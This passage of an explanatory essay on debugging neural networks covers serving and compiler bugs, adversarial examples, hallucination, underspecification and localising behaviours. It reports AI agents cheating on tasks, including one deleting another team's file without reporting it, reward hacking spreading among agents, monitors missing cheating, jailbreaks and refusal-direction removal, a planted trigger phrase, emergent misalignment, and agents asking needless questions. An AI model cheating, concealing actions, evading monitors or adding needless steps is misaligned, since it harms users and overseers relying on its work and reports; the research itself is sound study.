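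In another of the changes, Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and it restored the old default after users objected. The last change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short, which came with a 3 percent drop in performance on one evaluation. The engineers found it by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each, so they could trace the drop to a specific line even though that line contained no error.

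### One wrong operation among thousands

Google's engineers have since searched systematically for compiler faults like the one that affected Haiku 3.5. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, and that a single pass over the suite involved well over a million runs. Faults still escaped because the compiler merges and slices operations in far more combinations than anyone can test. Using automated test generation and teams of AI agents, the engineers have gotten more than 142 faults fixed. Most were silent, meaning the compiled program ran to the end and returned wrong numbers.

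Some machine learning failures come from simple bugs. In one case, a compiler numbered the positions in a list with 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values, so a program that wrote to position 5 also overwrote position 261. In another, the compiler skipped a step that should have cut 1.75 down to 1, so a running total came out as 1.75, 3.5 and so on instead of 1, 2 and so on. Before Google repaired one such bug, a customer's search system was losing about 30 percent of its top-ranked results without any error message.

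Finding the faulty operation is the hard part, since more than 40 percent of the compiled programs in a sample of around 200,000 had over 10,000 operations. Cano and colleagues cut a program into pieces, run each piece on the chip, and compare its output with that of an unoptimised version or a slower reference calculation. When the outputs differ, they step through the piece and read its intermediate values.

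One piece was supposed to compute the error left by rounding, but it returned zero for all 131,072 numbers because the compiler had skipped the rounding. The usual method of splitting the piece to look inside made the fault disappear, because writing the values to memory rounded them, so the engineers had to inspect the piece intact. They then forced the rounding in that piece alone, which made every value match the reference and left the rest of the model's arithmetic unchanged. This repair to a system that runs neural networks met all four conditions that the discount repair relied on.

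### Telling a fault from a learned behaviour

An engineer can make the same comparison for a whole model by running the weights and the failing input on a second serving stack, a separately written set of programs for running the model. If the failure disappears, the weights alone can't explain it, and the first stack is the most likely cause.

*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a bug in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Gemma 3 scored nearly 30 percent lower on a standard benchmark when run in vLLM, with no error message. Asked to add up a restaurant order, it priced each item correctly, then wrote the subtotal as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a final answer of $100. On a reference stack, it wrote the subtotal as 15 + 3 + 2 and reached the right answer, $29. Someone who saw only the vLLM answer might conclude that Gemma was bad at arithmetic. Developers spent months on wrong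 diagnoses before they found that vLLM was limiting how far back in the text every layer could attend, when only some layers should have had that limit.

The comparison has to allow for rounding, because two correct stacks rarely produce identical numbers. Gu and colleagues run the reference stack twice, once at the usual low precision and once at full precision, and calculate for each component:

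error ratio = distance of the suspect stack from full precision ÷ distance of the low-precision reference from full precision

Ekka, a debugging tool, compares each component with its counterpart in a correct reference stack and computes a ratio that is near 1 when rounding can explain the difference. In tests, 99 percent of the ratios for correct components were at most 1.41, while those for faulty components ranged from 3.13 to over 1,000. Ekka looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high, since every later component receives bad input. On 17 real faults, its first attempt, which could name three suspects, included the right component 80 percent of the time. Because Ekka needs a reference stack and a failure that recurs, it is less useful for timing bugs or damaged hardware.

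A clear difference between stacks doesn't always lead to a mistaken line of code. Gu and colleagues also studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, and attributed about 19 percent of the causes to numerical precision alone, with no logical defect. In most of the 70 cases, developers had also used simpler checks, such as switching settings one at a time or building a smaller example that still failed. The date a problem started can help as well. If the answers get worse on a day when nobody changed the weights, the engineer should look at what did change.

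If the failure occurs on both stacks, the cause may be in something they share. The prompt is the easiest to test, by removing its lines one at a time as Anthropic did. An engineer can then test the programs that prepare the data by running one raw example through both the training version and the serving version and comparing the resulting numbers. For the double-counted film review, this would give 6 and 3.

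None of these checks will catch a mistake that is identical in training and serving, because the weights have already adapted to it. The engineer then has to inspect the prepared data directly, correct whatever looks wrong and train again. Because training involves chance, two runs can differ even without a correction, so she needs several runs with the correction and several without it. She can afford this for a film-review classifier, but a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so she may have to judge the correction without retraining.

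## Deciding that a model's output is wrong

Every check described so far begins after somebody has decided that an output is wrong. In the shop, the pricing rule determined whether an output was wrong. Most of a neural network's outputs have no such rule, so an engineer has to decide what counts as a failure before she looks for its cause.

### Five hundred errors in ten thousand

Suppose the film-review classifier labels 10,000 new reviews, and 500 of its labels differ from the human ones. An engineer who treats every mismatch as a bug has 500 bugs to investigate. When she reads those reviews, she might find something like this.

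Thirty of the reviews reached the classifier as blank text because the loading program can't read one file format. This is an ordinary bug. It breaks a rule anyone would accept, that the classifier should receive the review it is judging. Rules can also cover the model's own behaviour. For example, adding a blank space at the end of a review must not change the verdict. This rule applies to every review, and the engineer can check it without knowing whether the review is favourable.

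Another 70 are reviews such as "better than the last one, which isn't saying much", which one reader would label favourable and another unfavourable. Changing the label would remove the error without any change to the classifier, so a policy for labelling mixed reviews would help the engineer more than a debugger would.

The other 400 are clear to any human reader, but their wording suggests the wrong verdict, as when a reviewer piles up sarcastic praise. The classifier's probabilities allow for such cases. Among 1,000 verdicts that carry an accurate probability of 0.95, about 50 will be wrong. None of those 50 violates a guarantee, because the developers can guarantee only a rate, such as at most 5 percent of verdicts wrong, much as reliability engineers set service-level targets. With 500 errors, the classifier just meets that specification.

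When the specification is a rate, the number of errors will vary by chance from batch to batch. If the true error rate is 5 percent, a fresh batch of 10,000 reviews will usually contain between about 457 and 543 errors. A count of 530 is therefore no cause for alarm, but 700 means that something has changed, although you can't tell what from the count alone. An acceptable average can also hide a broken rule. If most of the 400 errors fell on reviews written in one dialect, many developers would call that a failure because they also require equal treatment, which the 5 percent target left out.

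### Adversarial examples as bugs or features

Adversarial examples, such as a picture of a dog that a network labels a cat after an invisible change, look like clear errors. Researchers had mostly treated them as aberrations caused by the vast number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed instead that the network is using real information that people can't see.

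They define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, numbered +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of (class × feature) > 0

A feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging change to each image that a small limit allows. A feature can be useful without being robust. For example, a faint texture might reliably separate cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the pixels could make it indicate the wrong animal.

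To test whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and chose a new class for each training picture. For a picture of a dog, the new class might be cat. They used gradient descent to adjust the pixels, by amounts too small to see, until an ordinary trained classifier output "cat". They then labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on only these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. In one version they picked each new class at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

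| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new classes at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new classes by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because a classifier that learned only visible shapes from that set would label every dog a cat, for instance, and get almost every image wrong. The 43.7 percent accuracy must therefore come from the tiny changes to the pixels.

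The result suggests that an ordinary classifier behaves as its training objective specifies. The loss falls whenever the classifier uses a feature that predicts the label, and it contains no term for whether people can see that feature. People want invisible changes to leave the label unchanged, but developers have to add that requirement. One way is adversarial training, which replaces the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any permitted change to the picture could produce. Ilyas and colleagues also obtained a more robust classifier with ordinary training, after rebuilding the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used.

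Some adversarial examples don't fit this account, as Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained one target network and ten others of the same design from different random starting weights. He altered pictures so that the target gave a chosen wrong class while the other ten still gave the right one. The alterations worked on the target 98.6 percent of the time. They produced the same wrong class in a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for alterations made by the standard method. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own alterations, the new classifier scored 2.5 percent on correctly labelled pictures because it had learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

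Nakkiran also built a task with no invisible information to learn, in which a classifier must tell all-black pictures from all-white ones. The pixels had slight noise, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier for this task withstands pixel changes of up to 0.9. A network that he trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of the training pictures changed its classification of almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The weakness therefore came from fitting the wrong labels, and a programmer could reasonably call it a bug.

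Ilyas and colleagues accepted these findings in a reply published with Nakkiran's article. They wrote that they had meant only that adversarial examples "will not just go away as we fix bugs in our ...", not that all of them come from useful features. They also argued that the lack of transfer supports their explanation, in which two networks share an error when both have learned the same feature.

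Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a weakness in the random-class version. At least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy could come from faint robust features that the alterations had added to the pictures. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection because its visible shapes point strongly to the wrong labels, but Nakkiran's rerun of it with standard alterations gave mixed results. When he limited the overall size of the change, the new classifier agreed with the true labels 33.2 percent of the time and with the wrong labels it had trained on 27.3 percent of the time. When he limited the change to each pixel, it agreed with the true labels 23.7 percent of the time and with the wrong labels 40.4 percent of the time.

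Both sides therefore accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but disagree about how much each contributes. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* presents the case for bugs by analogy with a program written hastily to pass its tests, which will fail on cases the tests didn't cover. It then points out that separately trained networks often give the same wrong answer to the same altered picture, which unrelated mistakes would not explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with each other.

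Based on Nakkiran's transfer results, an engineer who has found an adversarial example can try the altered picture on a separately trained network. If that network makes the same mistake, the likely cause is something in the data that both networks learned. If it doesn't, the mistake may be a quirk of the first network.

### False statements from correct data

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations and argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces them even when the text contains no errors.

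Their argument links generating true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test that presents valid statements half the time and randomly chosen errors the other half. Any language model can take it, because the model assigns a probability to every statement. It "accepts" a statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

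rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up.

The proof adds up the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above the threshold and so will sometimes generate it. If the model rejects a valid statement, it has given too little probability to something that appears in real text. A calibrated model still spreads the right total probability over the statements it rejects, nearly all of which are errors.

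For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio in the formula is only about half a percentage point. If a model misjudges 10 percent of birthday statements on the test, it will generate false ones at least 19.5 percent of the time, minus δ. Ordinary training keeps δ small. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss, and gradient descent tends to find such improvements. An engineer who looks for a bug in the loss function won't find one, because the model generates false birthdays even when the loss function works as designed.

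How often a model makes mistakes depends on the kind of fact. Training text repeats the capitals of countries constantly, but a person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, and can't be deduced from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items that occur once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

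The full bound also subtracts a term that shrinks as the training data grows. By their formula, this term is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 1.5 points for 100 million, so the 20 percent figure is a good guide only for very large collections. The bound also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. Some falsehoods have causes other than a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which Kalai and colleagues attribute to a poor model, since a related model that spells the word out letter by letter gets it right.

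Developers try to suppress hallucinations in later training but only partly succeed. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version in Nature, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made many fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Reward signals can teach unwanted behaviour in a similar way.

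Whether a wrong guess counts as a failure therefore depends on the scoring rule, which the question usually leaves out. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the instructions, including a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn one point, abstaining would earn none, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it would score better by abstaining.

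The Nature version tested this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple safeguard in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

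The theory has limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues list themselves. It ignores how serious an error is. It also can't handle context that the prompt omits, as when a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobiles. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework, from 2024, doesn't define truth beyond what is in the training documents. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The later papers start from a set of valid statements instead, but someone still has to decide which statements are valid.

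Abstaining can also make a model less useful. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test in which an instruction to abstain without good evidence eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o, but also led the model to decline 10 percent of the questions it could have answered. Kalai and colleagues observe that hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But few people would want to use that program for anything outside its list, so developers have to choose how much wrong information to accept in exchange for more answers.

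### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a developer has a clear requirement that the test data doesn't capture. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use.

The film-review classifier can show how this happens. Suppose that in the data for both training and testing, every favourable review has two positive words and an exclamation mark, and every unfavourable review has neither. Consider two sets of weights:

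Classifier A: z = 2 × (positive words) − 2

Classifier B: z = 4 × (exclamation mark) − 2

Both classifiers give z = 2 for every favourable review and z = −2 for every unfavourable one, or probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the review is favourable. Their accuracy is the same, as is their loss on every example, so there is no reason to prefer one based on the training objective or the test. Then the website gets a review that reads "Terrible!" Classifier A gives it a 0.12 probability of being favourable, and classifier B gives it 0.88.

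B meets every requirement the developers put into the data, even though most people would call its verdict wrong. An engineer who compares B with A on the original test will find no difference. Her best option is to write down the missing requirement, that punctuation alone must not decide a verdict, and test it with reviews where the words and punctuation disagree. Pomerleau's road network had the same gap, since steering by the grass and steering by the road gave similar results until the car reached the bridge.

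Retraining doesn't reliably settle the matter. Many combinations of A and B fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches can depend on the starting weights. Two models with identical test scores may therefore need separate checks before either is used.

### What a cheating rate tells an engineer

Even when a rule is clear, developers often learn only how frequently a model breaks it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by acting on a computer, cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file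 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table combines rates from its tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
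| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These rates are useful for choosing between models. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance. A company that ran 10,000 similar tasks could expect about 80 cheats from the best model and 6,280 from the worst. The order of models with close scores is less certain, especially because the tracker's summary gives no margins of error.

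The average doesn't tell an engineer where to look. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. She could study the single bad scenario much as a programmer studies a failing test, but evenly spread cheating gives her no such starting point. Even measuring each scenario separately takes many runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and a model that cheats one time in ten has a 59 percent chance of not cheating in any of five runs. The shop's regression test needs only one run, because the discount program gives the same price every time.

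The measured rate of a behavior also depends on the test conditions as much as on the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. An engineer who measured agents working alone could badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

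Some cheating also goes unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another language model to look for cheating in the records of its own tests. Because that monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model. A falling rate may therefore mean that agents are cheating less or that they are hiding it better.

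A rate also doesn't measure how harmful the behavior is. Gray Swan's score counts a run in which an agent deletes another team's file the same as a run in which it takes a harmless shortcut. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

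## Whether a failure has a location in the network or its data

Once an engineer doing locate-and-delete debugging has decided that an output is wrong, they look for where the failure comes from. In the shop's discount program, a single comparison caused the failure, and the programmer could also detect and control the failure there.

In a neural network, the place where an engineer can detect a failure may not be the place that controls it, and the cause may be in neither. A researcher who claims to have located a behaviour may have found only one of the three.

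| Claim about a place | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Engineers can detect the failure there | Values at that place predict the failure |
| Engineers can control the failure from there | Changing those values starts or stops the failure |
| Something there caused the failure | Without that thing, the failure would not have arisen |

A parameter that can change a network's output did not necessarily cause that output. In the film-review classifier, positive words contributed far more to the sample review's score than the bias did, yet changing the bias alone can reverse the verdict. An engineer who saw the verdict reverse would be wrong to conclude that the bias had produced the original one.

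### Tracing a fact through a network

Facts make a convenient test case because they have clear right answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a language model stores them. At each layer, a model represents every token of the text as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its own corrections to those lists. Causal tracing tests which lists carry a given fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the location of the Space Needle:

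1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all the intermediate numbers. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run the prompt again, adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token and one layer, put the saved numbers back. Let the later layers compute as usual.
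4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.
5. Repeat for every token and layer.

In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once. The result is a fraction:

tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) ÷ (original probability − noisy probability)

If restoring one place raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.50, its tracing effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or 0.54.

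Averaged over many facts, the effects were strongest in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues also built ROME, a model-editing method that replaces a fact by changing weights in one layer. Its edits worked best in roughly the region that tracing had identified. The researchers concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

If a model stores a fact in a particular layer, editing that layer should work better than editing another. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then used the editing method ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers. For example, an edit might change the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

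Tracing did not predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

The numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain within a layer. But the high success rate is also evidence against a single location, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and edits to layer 6 still replaced them.

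Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts with four editing methods. Across all these tests, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation. The gain was largest in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

Their explanation is that information builds up as it passes through the layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. The bias does the same in the film-review classifier. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. They did not test this hypothesis and found it puzzling, because swapping a model's layers badly damages its performance.

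The experiments used short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J. Tracing helped show that ROME should act at the last token of the subject's name, but knowing where tracing had found a fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

### A single direction for refusal

The best evidence that a behaviour has a location comes from chat models' refusals of harmful requests. The location of refusal is a direction, a pattern across all the numbers in a layer's list. Like the film-review classifier, a direction gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the pattern is present.

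For example, a list of two numbers, (3, 1), has a weighted sum of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). To remove the direction, an engineer subtracts 2.6 times (0.6, 0.8) from the list, which leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose weighted sum is zero. Both numbers have changed, so the direction doesn't correspond to either number alone.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in each chat model they studied. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions they were given. Removing the direction largely stopped the refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

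Removing the direction suppresses refusal and adding it induces refusal, which is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal. The evidence about which layers matter is weaker, because the researchers removed the direction at every layer. The results also don't establish that refusal has a single internal source, since several separate processes could act through the same direction.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing on safety grounds and refusing because a request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, though adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place.

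The internal signal that reveals a problem can also differ from the one that controls the model's behavior. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews earlier work that found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal but not the signal of harm. An engineer monitoring that signal could detect the harmful request, but the model would still comply.

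### Needless questions in five model families

If engineers can find what controls a behaviour, they might be able to repair it by retraining only that part of the network. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested this on AI agents that ask questions their instructions have already answered. An agent saw three items and a one-line instruction, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and had to act or ask a question. Scenarios came in pairs with the same instruction but different items, so the instruction was clear in one and ambiguous in the other. An automatic rule stood in for a human supervisor and labelled the needless questions.

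The experiment required models that sometimes asked unnecessary questions and sometimes acted directly. Only five of 13 model families qualified. Four of the five asked unnecessary questions on 84 to 90 percent of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36 percent.

At each layer, Zavattari and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether it was about to ask a question. In cases where the question was needless, they shifted the activations at one layer and one token along the direction given by the classifier's weights. A strong push made the model act instead of asking in 72 to 100 percent of these cases. A milder push did so in 12 to 20 percent of cases in four model families and 75 percent in Phi-4. Random directions at the same layers had no such effect in any case, but the researchers tested them only with the milder push.

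A second classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers whether a request was ambiguous. In four families, it correctly classified requests as clear even when the model asked a needless question. Researchers tried to stop such questions in two families by changing the internal value that represented ambiguity, but this stopped at most 1 of 74 in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Detection of ambiguity already worked in the four families, so an engineer who improved it would probably not fix the needless questions. In Phi-4, the classifier's result was less certain when the model asked needlessly, so better detection might help there.

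Steering the model's behavior didn't single out one direction either. In Gemma, the researchers computed a direction for question style by comparing prompts that told the model to always ask with prompts that told it to never ask. With the milder push, this direction flipped all 76 needless questions, while the direction learned from the failures flipped only 9.

In Qwen, intervening while the model ran reduced total failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16 in three runs of 200 episodes. The researchers applied the push only when one classifier indicated a clear request and the other predicted that the model would ask a question. Telling the model in the system prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased the supervisor's interventions in every run.

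Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction permanent. They fine-tuned each model on the same corrected examples in two ways, changing only the layers around the located site or changing all the layers. A run passed if it halved both the supervisor's interventions and a broader measure of the supervisor's workload, lost no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lost no more than 5 points on a general test.

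| Model | Located site, as share of depth | Needless questions flipped by strong push | Passing runs, located layers only | Passing runs, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

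Qwen was the only model in which training just the located layers was consistently better. After this training, gemma never produced clarifying questions, even when the request was ambiguous. OLMo-3 no longer produced 12 to 15 of every hundred legitimate questions, and Nemo no longer produced 51 to 92. Results for Phi-4 varied from run to run.

An additional test on gemma suggests why a narrow edit can fail. Training three layers was not enough for the model to learn the correction. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned the crude rule "never ask". It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when 18 of its 26 layers were trained. The strength of the located direction did not predict this. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules in advance for predicting when a localised edit would succeed, but both failed on new models. One rule was based on the direction's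 overlap with question style and the other on its depth.

The agents worked in a small artificial setting, and nobody has shown that the results apply to agents doing real work. Still, the comparison is unusually direct because both kinds of fine-tuning used the same corrections and settings.

In 45 to 67 percent of episodes, three models asked a legitimate question, received the answer and then asked again. This was the first failure the researchers had planned to study, but they traced it to an ordinary bug in the scaffold, the program that runs the model and assembles its input, rather than to the weights. The scaffold left the agent's own question out of the next prompt. When the researchers included the question, the repetition vanished in both models they tested.

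Later, fine-tuning all of Qwen's layers produced the same symptom in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, even though the scaffold, the program around the model, now included the question. The symptom could therefore come from either the scaffold or the model's weights, so it makes sense to check the scaffold first.

### Behaviours with a known location

When researchers locate a behaviour in a trained model, they rarely have a known right answer to check the location against. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Latents to Wires*, created a known answer by planting a behaviour themselves. They trained a small Qwen model to claim that two different strings matched whenever a secret phrase appeared. In one version, training could change only eight units in layer 30. Their search method switched off nine components, all in that layer, and then restored as many as it could. In the end, switching off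 just one of the eight units removed the behaviour and left the model's other abilities intact.

In another version, Jin and colleagues planted the same behaviour in eight units in each of three layers. The search now switched off 315 components, and 148 of them had to stay off. The behaviour disappeared, but the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 79 to 65. How easily an engineer can locate and remove a behaviour therefore depends on how training distributed it.

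Developers can also decide in advance where a network will store certain knowledge. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method for confining dual-use knowledge to modules that developers can switch on or off. Ordinary training has no step that confines knowledge to one place.

Small edits can sometimes help even when nobody planned a location for the failure. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model investigated why a smaller one got stuck in loops while reasoning. The larger model changed 131,072 of the smaller model's weights, about 0.016 percent, and the smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The experiment did not compare the edit with random edits of the same size, so it is uncertain how much those particular weights mattered.

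Koltcov and colleagues had an AI agent edit a small mathematics model. On differential equations, changing at most 0.0084 percent of the weights substantially raised the score, which measured how closely an answer's notation matched a reference answer. The edits had changed the notation, but the share of correct solutions didn't increase. On a task of identifying emotions in text, edits did improve the classifications, raising their score from 0.10 to at least 0.40 on a scale of 0 to 1. Standard methods achieved much of the same gain, but only after the agent had found where and how to edit.

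### A narrow dataset with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. On subjects unrelated to programming, the resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The fine-tuning data clearly caused the misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described two control experiments in his talk *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code produced almost none if the prompts asked for such code and gave a reason. An engineer could therefore trace the failure to the dataset and avoid it by using a different one, but could not trace it to the insecure code alone, because the effect also depended on the accompanying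 request.

Other datasets produce the same effect. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even extreme sports caused it more often than insecure code did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists later demonstrations, some with harmless or unrelated data, in many model families. Models that differ only in the random seed of their fine-tuning can also end up with different amounts of misalignment, according to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post by the original researchers.

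OpenAI researchers then looked for the behaviour inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first one's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found several that they called misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activity helped predict whether a model would become misaligned.

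Evans told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers can use such a feature to turn evil behaviour up or down. But Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) that turning down these features reduces misalignment without eliminating it. Finding the features also involves human judgement. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes ranking features by how much fine-tuning changed them, then picking the relevant ones by hand from written descriptions.

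Here, the features that help detect the failure also help control it, but they are probably not its original cause. A common explanation is that the model had already learned these personas from its earlier training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened them because a harmful persona makes such advice more likely, which lowers the loss. The persona may also have legitimate uses, such as writing dialogue for a villain. If this explanation is right, the toxic persona is not a defective part, and the gradient steps that strengthened it worked as designed.

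### Tracing a failure to training examples

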